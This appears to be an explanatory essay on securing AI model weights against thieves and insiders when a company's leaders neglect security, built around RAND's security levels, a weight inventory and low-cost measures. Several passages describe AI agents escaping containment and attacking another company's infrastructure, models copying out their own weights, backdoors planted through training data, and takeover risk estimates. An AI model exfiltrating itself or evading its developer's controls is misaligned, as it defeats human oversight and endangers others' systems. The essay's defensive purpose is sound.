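# Protecting AI model weights from theft and insiders when company leaders do not make it a priority

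## Model weights, insiders and the company that does not prioritize security

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model consists of a fixed arrangement of calculations, called its architecture, and a very long list of weights that determine what those calculations produce. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its job well, and the developer then saves them as files. For a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, the files total roughly one to ten terabytes, and anyone who copies them has the model.

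Attackers can steal model weights in the same ways they steal other data, such as by getting a password from an employee, breaking into a server that nobody has updated, finding a forgotten second copy, or paying a bribe. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes defenses ranging from ordinary good practice to isolated networks and heavily guarded buildings. The more expensive measures need the support of executives, some of whom do not want them enough to pay for them. A few employees at such a company may still care a great deal about security. The practical question is then how much they can protect at low cost, in the open, and with the agreement of the colleagues whose systems they would be changing.

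### What a thief gains

Reproducing a model without its weights requires computing power, training data and the methods used to build it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a final training run is only a small part of the total cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of spending on research and development computing.

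A thief with the weights skips all of this. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, but RAND put the cost of this in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, but the structure of the weights may reveal it. The stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring or usage restrictions, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND cites leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and counts at least one of the two among the leading models of its time.

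Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of weights or other secrets out of a company's systems. Securing the weights does not prevent imitation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's output to produce a likeness of it without accessing the weights. According to an Anthropic disclosure that Denain and Wu cite, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude, in what Anthropic described as a campaign to train on Claude's output.

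The size of model weights makes them easier to protect. Moving several terabytes takes time and leaves traces in network records, and nobody can memorize that much data. Weights are also discrete files, so a company can require that they stay on its servers. Most people who work with a model don't need to read the whole file. They can use a copy-resistant interface, which is software that lets people use or study a model without letting them read out its weights in bulk.

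*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work from model weights to algorithmic insights, the ideas and methods behind a model. These insights are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Unlike weights, they have no natural "size defense" (the paper's term), and some of the most valuable are also the most compact. Experts at the project's workshop thought that an idea on the scale of the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

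They also point out that an insight can be worth more than any single model, because its holder can use it in every later generation. But the holder needs chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights work immediately. Access to weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. These are good reasons for a team with little money and even less authority to start with the weights. Such a team can also realistically guard a few very large files, but not everything that several hundred researchers know.

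### Outsiders, insiders and the models themselves

Theft by outsiders is a familiar threat to model weights. RAND listed 38 ways to steal them, from exploiting known software flaws to extortion and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority against real targets.

An insider is anyone with authorized access who could misuse it. The term covers an employee with a grudge, an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or threatened, and a spy who applied for the job in order to steal. People disagree about whether it also covers the staff of a compute provider, the company that owns or runs the data centers where a developer keeps its models. Someone with valid credentials can still act without authorization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, count an employee as acting without authorization if they are allowed to see a secret but give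 it to someone who is not.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported an alleged recording attempt involving OpenAI, which researchers took as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The case concerned ideas more than files, but a hidden microphone could well pick up a password or the name of the server that holds a model's weights.

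Insiders can do damage without taking anything. Someone who can change a company's training infrastructure (the computers, code, data stores and job schedulers it uses to train and modify its models) can change what a model learns. A few planted examples in the training data, or an edit to the training code, might leave the finished model with a hidden loyalty or a flaw that appears only in response to a trigger. Monitoring outgoing data misses this tampering because no large file leaves the company. RAND's 2024 work covers the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, but sets the integrity of models aside as a separate problem.

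The remaining danger is that a model copies its own weights to an outside server. Developers now run AI agents inside their own systems with credentials and permission to execute code, which gives the agents much of the access a human insider has. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Breaking into another company is different from copying out one's own weights, but both require an agent to get out of the environment in which its developer meant to keep it, which models have now done.

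### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

How secure a system is depends on who is attacking it. RAND therefore sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5:

- **SL1** can likely thwart OC1, amateur attempts: about one person with limited security expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
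- **SL2** can likely thwart most of OC2, opportunistic professionals: about one broadly capable hacker with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some infrastructure already in place.
- **SL3** can likely thwart OC3, which combines criminal syndicates (about ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million) with insiders, who have far less money and skill but significant access.
- **SL4** can likely thwart most of OC4, the standard operations of leading state hackers: about 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million and state resources such as legal cover.
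- **SL5** is a system of which one could plausibly claim that it thwarts most of OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states: about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years and up to $1 billion.

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 has everything that SL1 and SL2 require. The definitions become less confident at the higher levels, going from "can likely thwart" to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". SL4 and SL5 together make up state-level security, which is far beyond what a small team could arrange. But RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

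RAND's vocabulary has since spread. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI laboratories and government partners, uses the term SL5 and argues that companies must start now to have the option of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. Some developers also define their commitments by RAND's scale.

For a company with reluctant leaders, the most important distinction is between SL2 and SL3. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND notes that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level to include them, and reducing the risk from them is one of its main goals. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about much, especially at SL4 and SL5, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

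Readers of a company's security promises can easily miss that they may not cover insiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, quotes one developer that commits to protection against several kinds of misuse "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2". The developer adds that it means RAND's goals and principles, not the specific measures RAND lists. Taken at its word, such a commitment covers a freelance hacker with $10,000 but not a senior researcher with a grudge, who may already have permission to open the files.

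RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, but the measures needed for each overlap only partly. A team that cannot afford SL3 can therefore choose the measures that address insiders, some of which will also hinder an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. This partial set does not meet SL3, and nobody should tell executives or the public that it does.

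### Ten concerned employees

The scenario of a few worried staff at an indifferent company comes from Buck Shlegeris's January 2025 post, *Ten people on the inside*. Shlegeris, who works on safety techniques at Redwood Research, sorts AI developers by how much care they will take. The most careful would want less than a 1% chance that their AI systems escape in the first year of deployment. Shlegeris doubts that developers will meet this standard under competitive pressure, and then considers a much worse case in which the developer is in a rush, incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it.

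Ten people at this company worry seriously about catastrophe. The company talks about AI risk in general but does little about it, and gives little thought to the danger that a model might work against the people who run it. Like many startups, it is a "do-ocracy", where whoever takes on a task mostly decides how to do it, so the ten have some freedom to build things. But they have very little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as firing them would be more trouble than leaving them alone.

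Any measure the ten introduce has to be cheap and require almost nothing from anyone else. The company will roll back any measure that makes a colleague's work harder. A measure can be as complicated as they like if only their own team has to deal with the complexity. Shlegeris thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the risk from their company if they were thoughtful about it, though several commenters on the post disagreed.

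Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten people having 3% of the company's compute. Commenters debated that figure too. One calculated that ten people among perhaps a thousand researchers would get 1% by headcount, then argued for more. Another started from the same 1%, worked down to about 0.3%, and thought useful safety work was still possible. As a rough guide, 3% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 would be $150 million, and 0.3% would be $15 million.

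The exact share of computing power hardly matters for guarding weights, because removing an old permission or recording who opened a file takes almost none. Such measures do have a compliance cost, which is the extra time and trouble they cause the people who must follow them. The ten will exhaust other people's tolerance for that long before they run out of chips.

Shlegeris was writing about models that turn against their developers, but the scenario applies fairly well to theft, because a file that is hard for a thief to copy is usually hard for a model to copy too. One difference is that a team that studies or monitors AI behavior can do much of its work on its own, while a team that wants to protect weights nearly always has to change a system that belongs to someone else.

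In October 2025, Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt ranked five situations, including this kind of company, by how much political will exists to deal with the danger (*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt, 2025). An AI-generated abstract of the post describes them as follows. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to make its models safe. Plan D assumes minimal institutional support, with a small internal team directing limited compute at the problem, much as Shlegeris's ten do. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, and the main task is to create some political will.

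The same abstract gives Greenblatt's estimates of the risk that AI systems take over as 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments and are not based on experiments. The lead times are more directly relevant to protecting weights. A company that plans to use a lead of several months for safety work loses much of that lead if a rival copies its best model. Under Plan D, company leaders have not set aside any such time, but this does not make the weights harder to steal.

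### What leadership buy-in means

A company has leadership buy-in for security when its executives treat security as a priority and give it a budget and authority. Without buy-in, product deadlines take priority over security work whenever the two conflict. Security has no budget of its own, and executives have not authorized anyone to overrule a team that objects.

RAND assumes some buy-in from company leaders even in its benchmarks for lower security levels. Its SL2 list includes managers who promote a security mindset, funding for rapid incident response and qualified staff available at all times. Ten volunteers cannot supply these, so a company without buy-in will probably miss parts of SL2 even while its volunteers adopt useful measures from SL3. But RAND says its lists are not a compliance regime and that a company may reach the same goals by other means.

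Staff can still improve security when executives are indifferent to it but have not prohibited the work. Executives who take no interest in storage permissions have normally left them to the system owner, which is the team with authority to change a given system, such as the storage, cluster or security team. If the storage team agrees that access to old model files should lapse after 90 days without use, and that decision is within its authority, the change is legitimate even if no executive has heard of it. If the storage team refuses, the concerned staff can argue, offer to do the work themselves, ask for a smaller change or take the matter to a manager, but they cannot bypass the team.

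An employee who uses administrator rights to rewrite access rules, install monitoring or move weights without the owner's agreement has committed insider misconduct, even with a good motive. Anyone who reviews the records will see a person with valid credentials quietly changing the controls around the company's most valuable files, which is also how a theft might begin. A secret rule will also eventually break someone's training job, and after an engineer spends a day finding out why, the storage team will have good reason to refuse the next request.

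## Finding every copy of the weights and everyone who can reach them

Before a small team can protect model weights, it has to know where they are. At SL2, RAND calls for moving every copy onto a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and describes this as a prerequisite for many other forms of security. Access rules and logs work only on the systems where someone has set them up. An old test server may have neither, so a thief who finds a copy there can bypass the protections on the main copy.

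RAND gives examples that don't involve AI models. Uber kept backups of user databases in a separate environment that was less secure than its live service, and attackers exploited that. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public because an access token opened more storage than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations that contained passwords and keys. Thirty-eight terabytes is enough to hold three copies of even a very large frontier model.

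An inventory is also one of the easiest projects for ten concerned employees to take on, because it changes no permissions and breaks nobody's training job. Most of the work is asking system owners for lists they can already produce. The storage team can list large files, the cluster team can list who may submit jobs, and whoever manages accounts can list the members of each group. The ten still need the owners' agreement before they search anything. The inventory would be very useful to a thief, so they should keep it somewhere restricted, preferably with the security team.

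### Searching the five settings

RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect its models: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and the premises of other organizations that run the model themselves. A team can search these settings for copies of the weights in that order. Its inventory should list each copy separately, with its location, version, purpose and owner, who can read it, and when the owner expects to delete it.

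Training produces the most copies. Engineers save checkpoints during a run so they can resume it after a crash, and each checkpoint contains a full set of weights. A 90-day run that saves twice a day and deletes nothing leaves 180 copies, the last of them nearly as capable as the finished model. A thief may even prefer checkpoints from before safety training, because they have not yet been trained to refuse requests. RAND lists leftover checkpoints among the copies that companies keep unknowingly. The cluster team can usually say where each run wrote its files, and the search should include failed runs.

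Research models are hard to inventory mainly because there are many kinds. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting the models that developers use internally, lists several that an inventory should cover. "Helpful-only" models lack built-in safeguards, and staff use them for safety evaluations. "Model organisms" are models that researchers have trained to misbehave in order to study the behavior. Other variants have extra skill or fewer restrictions in fields such as cybersecurity. The essay points out that a company may never evaluate the capabilities of a variant it does not plan to release. In that case, nobody has decided how much protection the variant needs.

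Researchers also make copies for convenience. RAND mentions copies that researchers meant to be temporary, and its SL2 benchmark requires companies to store weights only on servers, never on laptops. But in the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on SL5, reported that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though he expected this to become less common. The storage team's lists will not show these copies. The simplest way to find them is to ask the researchers, who will answer more honestly if nobody gets into trouble for having one.

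The inventory also includes models used inside the company, both those that employees work with every day and those that run in the background, such as models that monitor other models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report as a public example of an inventory of internal models. According to the essay, that report groups models by name, so internal derivatives of Claude Opus 4.6 appear to fall under the same heading as the public version. That may be enough for outside readers, but a security team needs to list the derivatives separately because one of them may sit on a server with much looser permissions.

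To serve the public, a developer loads the same weights onto many machines, often in several data centers. The inventory should include the central storage that supplies those machines and any local disks that keep a copy to speed up loading. It is easier to miss test servers, old versions that engineers keep in case an update fails, and models that customers have fine-tuned through the developer's service. Recording which compute provider runs each data center is useful because the provider's staff may also have access.

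The developer normally can't search a partner's premises, so it has to rely on contracts and delivery records. These should show who received which version and whether they have confirmed deleting it. If no such records exist, the team should write down that the number of outside copies is unknown.

Any of the five settings can contain backups. Automatic snapshots may preserve a checkpoint for weeks after its owner deletes it. RAND also notes several cases in which companies disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

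File names are an unreliable way to find copies, because researchers rename files and a model may consist of hundreds of smaller ones. Searching by total folder size works better, but the threshold has to be well below the size of the full model. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. A version compressed to 4 bits per weight takes up 500 gigabytes, and RAND warns that such versions still perform decently. It adds that a thief might get dangerous capabilities from only a portion of some models, perhaps a quarter, which would be 125 gigabytes of the compressed version. A search for folders over 1 terabyte would miss both the compressed version and a quarter of it. A threshold of 100 gigabytes would catch them, along with many datasets that someone then has to rule out.

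The search also has to be repeated. At SL2, RAND expects a company either to use technical controls that prevent unapproved copies or to look for them regularly. A team without authority over the storage system can probably arrange only the regular searches.

### Counting people in three rings

The next step is to find out who can reach each copy. A company's official list of people with access often comes from one permission group on one storage system. More people than that have access, and it helps to count them in three rings.

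The innermost ring contains everyone who can read the weight files on any system where the search found a copy. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gives its users full access to the weights. Researchers who use these tools belong in this ring, even if they have never thought of themselves as handling weights.

The second ring contains people who can run code on machines that hold the weights. A machine ordinarily has to decrypt a model before running it, so encrypting the stored files does not stop a program with enough privileges on the same machine from reading the weights. Job schedulers can also give researchers access in a less obvious way. On some clusters, a researcher submits code and the scheduler runs it under a shared service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If that account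 can read the weights, so can the researcher's code, whatever the researcher's own permissions are.

The outer ring consists of people who can grant either kind of permission, including cloud administrators, managers who can add members to a group, and help-desk staff who can reset a colleague's password and security key. Some companies also have "break glass" accounts for emergencies or legal compliance, which may give access to every relevant encryption key. RAND is particularly concerned about these accounts because they bypass many other defenses and some of the departments that hold them are not very technical and are easier to attack.

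The count should include software too. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, the security team should track which individuals, devices, services and processes have access to what. If an AI agent can read the weights, everyone who can give that agent instructions probably belongs in the second ring.

Suppose a company's official list of people who can reach the weights has 60 names. The team collects the lists for every other route to the weights it has found and removes anyone it has already counted.

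| Route to the weights | People with this route | Already counted | Newly found | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official list for the main storage | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Old project group that can still read checkpoints | 85 | 45 | 40 | 100 |
| Staff who manage backups | 12 | 2 | 10 | 110 |
| Researchers whose jobs run under a shared account | 240 | 90 | 150 | 260 |
| On-call engineers with administrator rights on public servers | 30 | 10 | 20 | 280 |
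| Cloud and account administrators | 18 | 6 | 12 | 292 |
| Managers who can add people to the groups above | 25 | 20 | 5 | 297 |
| Help-desk staff who can reset accounts | 14 | 0 | 14 | 311 |

The company has 311 people with effective access, more than five times its official figure, and none of the extra 251 has broken a rule. The shared account gives access to 150 of them. Presumably somebody set it up so researchers wouldn't have to request permission for every job, and nobody considered that it would also give them access to the weights. Another 40 have access through the old project group because they kept their permissions when they changed teams.

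The 311 people do not all pose the same risk. A member of the old project group could copy a checkpoint directly, whereas a help-desk worker would first have to take over a colleague's account, and the colleague would probably notice being locked out. This is a good reason to report the rings separately: 110 people can read the files, another 170 can run code next to them, and the other 31 can give themselves or others access.

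RAND's SL3 benchmark would allow 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits its output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. At the invented company, at least 110 people can make a copy, because anyone who can read a file can also copy it. Removing their access is a separate job, but based on the table, the shared account and the old group seem like the places to start.

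### Three cases that began outside the developer

In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA language model with researchers who applied for them. Early the next month, someone posted a link to the files on a public message board, and Meta had no way to get the weights back. Like the other best-known leaks of model weights, this one did not start with a break-in at the developer.

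In January 2024 a compressed version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of an early-access customer. This account of how the weights leaked comes from the company itself.

Both companies had deliberately given the files to outsiders, so neither had really forgotten about a copy. An inventory would have recorded the recipients but not stopped them from passing the files on. It could still have shown each company how many organizations held a complete copy, which is useful to know before sending out another.

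In the third case, unauthorized people used a model, but no one has reported that they took its weights. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. They proved this to the reporters with screenshots and a live demonstration.

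One of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the users reportedly got in with that person's credentials (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They apparently found the model by guessing its web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) reports that some of their knowledge of Anthropic's practices came from an earlier theft of data from Mercor, a company that works on AI training.

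Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity center, reported three unauthorized users and repeated Anthropic's statement that it had revoked their access.

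Revoking access would not have helped if the group had taken the weights. Ordinary use of a model can also expose part of its weights. RAND cites researchers who extracted one component of the weights of several OpenAI models through customer access. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

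People who can only send a model questions therefore fall outside the three rings, but a restricted model still needs a list of them. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, guessed that thousands of people had access to Mythos Preview through the roughly 40 companies Anthropic had approved. An inventory limited to Anthropic's own employees and servers would have left out both those people and the contractor's account.

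## Choosing measures that need no decision from the top

Once the ten concerned employees know where the weights are and who can reach them, they will probably have more problems than they can fix. RAND's lists for SL1 to SL3 contain roughly a hundred measures, grouped by the attacker they are meant to stop and not by how many people have to agree to them. The lists don't rank the measures by importance, and the experts RAND consulted agreed less about which measures matter most than about which belong at each level. The ten can, however, find out fairly easily which measures their colleagues would accept.

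### Five questions to ask about a measure

1. Who has to approve it?
2. Whose daily work changes, and by how much?
3. What does it cost in money and engineer-weeks?
4. Can its owner undo it quickly?
5. Which attacker does it stop?

The answer to the question about approval should be a particular person or team. If the storage team can approve a measure at its next weekly meeting, the ten need nobody else. If the storage team, the cluster team and the head of research must all agree, the ten need a manager all three listen to. Hiring staff, giving outsiders access or making rules for every employee needs an executive's approval.

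Security measures often take more staff time to use than to build. Suppose an engineer spends two weeks, or 80 hours, building an approval page that 240 researchers each spend one minute a day using. That adds up to four hours a day, so after 20 working days the researchers have spent as much time on the page as the engineer did. A project plan will include the engineer's two weeks but probably not the researchers' minutes.

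A system owner risks less by agreeing to a measure that is easy to undo. The storage team can turn off a new log within minutes if it slows the system down. Encryption is harder to reverse, and if someone loses the only key, the company loses the model. For measures in between, the ten can offer a trial on one cluster, with a date for deciding whether to keep it.

Asking about the attacker rules out measures that are merely easy. SL2 includes shredding printed documents, which is sensible but does little to prevent weight theft, because two terabytes of weights is too much to print. Asking also helps the ten avoid putting all their effort into stopping one kind of theft. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind does not make up for a gap in another.

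Hardware security keys, small devices that prove a person's identity at login, do well on this test. A fake login page cannot easily defeat them, and RAND requires them at SL2 for anyone who works directly with the weights or with code that can access them. The team that runs the login system can approve the keys. Two each for the 311 people with access at the invented company would cost about $31,000 at an assumed $50 per key, and setup might take a few engineer-weeks. If something goes wrong, the team can restore the old login method the same day. The keys stop an outsider who has tricked someone out of a password, but not an insider, who has a key too.

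RAND's version of the rule requires people to use the key for every sensitive interaction, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds. Someone who works with weight files all day would find that much more annoying than one tap each morning. Starting with the morning tap would fall short of RAND's benchmark, but the company's researchers would probably tolerate it.

Collecting logs is even easier. SL1 calls for a record of which account accessed the weights and when, and SL2 calls for a record that people can add to but not edit. The storage team can set this up in a week or two without changing anyone else's work. If somebody reviews the log, it can help identify a thief, but it does not prevent theft.

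### Sorting RAND's lists

The same questions divide RAND's measures into those a system owner can adopt alone, those that need a middle manager or several teams, and those that need executives. The costs below are rough guesses for a company of about 1,000 employees. Some measures would need a different person's approval at a company with a different structure.

| Who must approve | Measure and RAND level | Whose daily work changes | Likely cost | Quick to undo? | Attacker it mainly hinders |
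|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | Hardware security keys (SL2) | People who can reach the weights, by seconds per login | $31,000 and 2–4 engineer-weeks | Yes | Outsiders with stolen passwords |
| System owner | Access logs that nobody can edit (SL1 and SL2) | Nobody's | 1–2 engineer-weeks, plus storage | Yes | Insiders and outsiders, after the event |
| System owner | Removing permissions people no longer need (SL2) | Anyone who loses access by mistake | 1–2 engineer-weeks, then a day a month | Yes | Insiders, and outsiders using their accounts |
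| System owner | Monitoring of critical security settings (SL2) | Nobody's | 1–2 engineer-weeks | Yes | Insiders and outsiders |
| System owner | Encrypted weights, with keys in a management system (SL2) | Engineers whose jobs read the files, during the switch | 3–6 engineer-weeks | No | Thieves of disks and backups |
| System owner | Two-person approval for the owner's own sensitive code (SL3) | The owner's team | Days | Yes | An insider acting alone |
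| System owner | Decoy files (SL3) | Nobody's | Days | Yes | Anyone exploring the system |
| Manager or several teams | Weights on servers only, never on laptops (SL2) | Researchers who use local copies | 2–4 engineer-weeks | Yes | Thieves and hackers of laptops |
| Manager or several teams | Security updates within 7 days on personal devices and 21 on production systems (SL2) | Everyone, occasionally | Continuing part-time work | Yes | Outsiders using known flaws |
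| Manager or several teams | Practice phishing emails (SL2) | Everyone, occasionally | About a week per round | Yes | Outsiders who deceive staff |
| Manager or several teams | Review by an accredited outside firm (SL2) | Security team and system owners | Tens of thousands of dollars | Ends with the contract | Mostly outsiders |
| Manager or several teams | Permissions that expire unless renewed (SL3) | Everyone with access | 4–8 engineer-weeks | Yes | Insiders, and outsiders using their accounts |
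| Manager or several teams | Weights in a few central locations (SL3) | Most researchers | Months | No | Insiders and outsiders |
| Manager or several teams | Copy-resistant interfaces (SL3) | Researchers who study or train models | Many months | No | Insiders, and outsiders using their accounts |
| Executives | Public backing for a security mindset (SL2) | Nobody's | Almost nothing | Yes | None directly |
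| Executives | Qualified responders available day and night (SL2) | The security team | Several salaries or a contract | No | Insiders and outsiders |
| Executives | Sign-off for each full copy of the weights (SL3) | Engineers who set up servers | Little money, some delay | Yes | Insiders |
| Executives | Full insider-risk program (SL3) | Everyone | Staff, legal advice and repeated screening | No | Insiders |
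| Executives | Funded elite outside attack team (SL3) | Security team and system owners | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | Ends with the contract | Insiders and outsiders |
| Executives | Security team of 24 people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger (SL3) | The security team | 50 salaries | No | Insiders and outsiders |

Even SL2 includes a measure that costs almost nothing but needs the company's leaders, which is their public backing for a security mindset. It may still be worth asking for, because an executive who won't pay for security might sign a two-sentence message that the ten have drafted. A system owner could then point to the message when someone complains about a new rule.

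The elite outside attack team is expensive, and RAND wants it to have more access than any storage team can promise on the company's behalf: employee credentials, the company's code and system designs, and anything else the testers need to test part of the system.

A full insider-risk program includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. It may also include a warning that the company will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files. But the ten can ask for parts of it separately. RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors access to the weights, which might deter some of them, and a security team that already keeps the logs can do this with one message. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases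 where employees were convicted of exfiltration. A simple way to report concerns is therefore useful even without the screening, if someone follows up on the reports.

RAND generally recommends getting one level's measures working well before spending much on the next. The ten cannot follow this strictly, because they can set up decoy files, an SL3 measure, but cannot provide the round-the-clock responders that SL2 calls for. When two measures are equally easy, though, the one from the lower level is usually the better choice. Decoy files are controversial, and RAND reports that many experts consider them ineffective, so they might deserve a few days of work but probably not a few months.

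### Shah's objection

Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* raised a serious objection to the whole approach. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher drawing on experience at Google, wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's workflow harder. He thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating the complexity of production systems and the companies that build them. Another commenter agreed, adding that people at such companies get something barely working and move on, so anyone who wants to change it later must offer a benefit that justifies the risk of breaking it.

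Greenblatt, answering an earlier skeptic in the same discussion, had argued that much of what the ten would want to do is obviously reasonable and could be justified from several perspectives. The examples were monitoring how staff use models internally, training a model to give forecasts or advice, and using models for safety research. For the same reason, Greenblatt thought the ten could get more computing power than the 1% their headcount suggests, and Shlegeris's figure of 3% came from that argument.

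Shah put the share nearer 0.3%, reasoning that the ten don't need much computing power. The company also presumably finds their work less useful than its other researchers' work, since otherwise those researchers would already be doing the same work. Another commenter found 3% implausibly generous, and guessed that it was more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, before withdrawing the promise.

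Shah later made an exception for asynchronous monitoring, in which a team reviews what AI systems have done without delaying their work. It would make some workflows harder, though "probably not a ton", and the team could combine it with analyses that the company finds useful. This is close to Greenblatt's argument. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how many such measures exist, which for weight protection can be checked by going through the list.

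Shah's standard is strict. Elsewhere in the discussion, Shah counts bothering other people for information as making their work harder. By that standard even an inventory of the weights fails, because the storage team has to spend an afternoon listing its files. It seems more useful to distinguish a one-off favor, which an engineer will probably have forgotten by next month, from a daily burden, such as a form that a researcher has to fill in every morning.

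If one-off favors are acceptable, access logs, monitoring of security settings, decoy files and removing unused permissions all remain options. At the invented company, 40 people had kept access through an old project group. Most would never notice losing it, but one or two might, so the storage team should be ready to restore access quickly for anyone who still has a good reason to have it.

Some measures that change people's work still qualify under Greenblatt's argument. Tapping a hardware key can be quicker than copying a code from a phone. Two-person approval adds little work for engineers who already review each other's code. Deleting old checkpoints saves storage. If a training run leaves 180 checkpoints of 2 terabytes each, they take up 360 terabytes, which costs $7,200 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte. That is a trivial sum for a frontier developer, but a storage team that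 is running out of space may welcome a reason to delete them.

One respondent suggested that Shah was relying too much on experience at Google, which has more complicated production systems than most companies, and that the ten would mostly deal with models used internally. This is a good reason to start with the research systems, where a mistake may interrupt an experiment rather than cut off paying customers of the public service.

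Shah's objection is much stronger against the measures that matter most for insiders. RAND names three critical or foundational parts of SL3: reducing the number of people with authorized access, making it harder to copy the weights through the tools people use, and adding independent layers of defense. Removing unused permissions begins to reduce the number of people with access. But 110 people at the invented company can read the files, and getting close to RAND's limits would mean taking access away from researchers who use it every week. Copy-resistant interfaces would make many of them change their tools. The measures that withstand Shah's objection are therefore better at stopping outsiders with stolen passwords, and at catching careless thieves, than at stopping a determined researcher who already has permission to open the weights.

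One commenter also worried that a company might close its teams off from each other, so the ten people would have to ask someone in each team to carry out checks for them. The company might decide that people concerned about misalignment always cause problems, and stop hiring them. Or, if AI automates enough of the work, a tiny trusted group could run the most important project in secret. Shah pointed out that information normally flows poorly in any fast-moving organization with more than a thousand people, even without a deliberate policy.

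Closed-off teams make it harder for the ten to complete an inventory, but they also keep hundreds of other employees away from the weights. A secret project is more worrying, because its model may be the company's most valuable and the ten would not know it existed. The ten can reduce the risk of being shut out by asking for only a few things at a time. They can also present their proposals as protection for company property, which is true and does not require anyone to agree with them about AI.

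### Why one costly rule can sink several cheap ones

The ten also have to consider the total effort their measures require. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees from two major commercial organizations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The main factors were the burdens and benefits that employees experienced or expected for themselves, and those they thought the organization would face. The paper found that people follow security practices up to a certain point, after which their compliance declines, and proposed that employees have a "compliance budget", a limited amount of effort they are willing to put into security.

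*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a later set of slides by Sasse, describes the method in more detail. The researchers used the interviews to work out the burdens and benefits of individual tasks involving passwords, encryption and software patches. The burden employees perceived mattered more than the burden that could be measured, and it accumulated from one task to the next. Seventeen interviews can suggest why people stop complying, but they cannot show how much burden employees at an AI company would accept before they stopped.

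Suppose a researcher will tolerate ten minutes of security work a week. Using a hardware key takes two minutes, renewing permissions takes three, and recording the reason for each new copy of a model takes three, so the researcher tolerates all eight minutes. Then someone adds a form for moving any file off the cluster, and filling it in takes another 15 minutes a week. The researcher might skip only the form, but could also start borrowing a colleague's login, stop recording copies and complain to a manager about security in general. The manager is likely to want all four rules removed.

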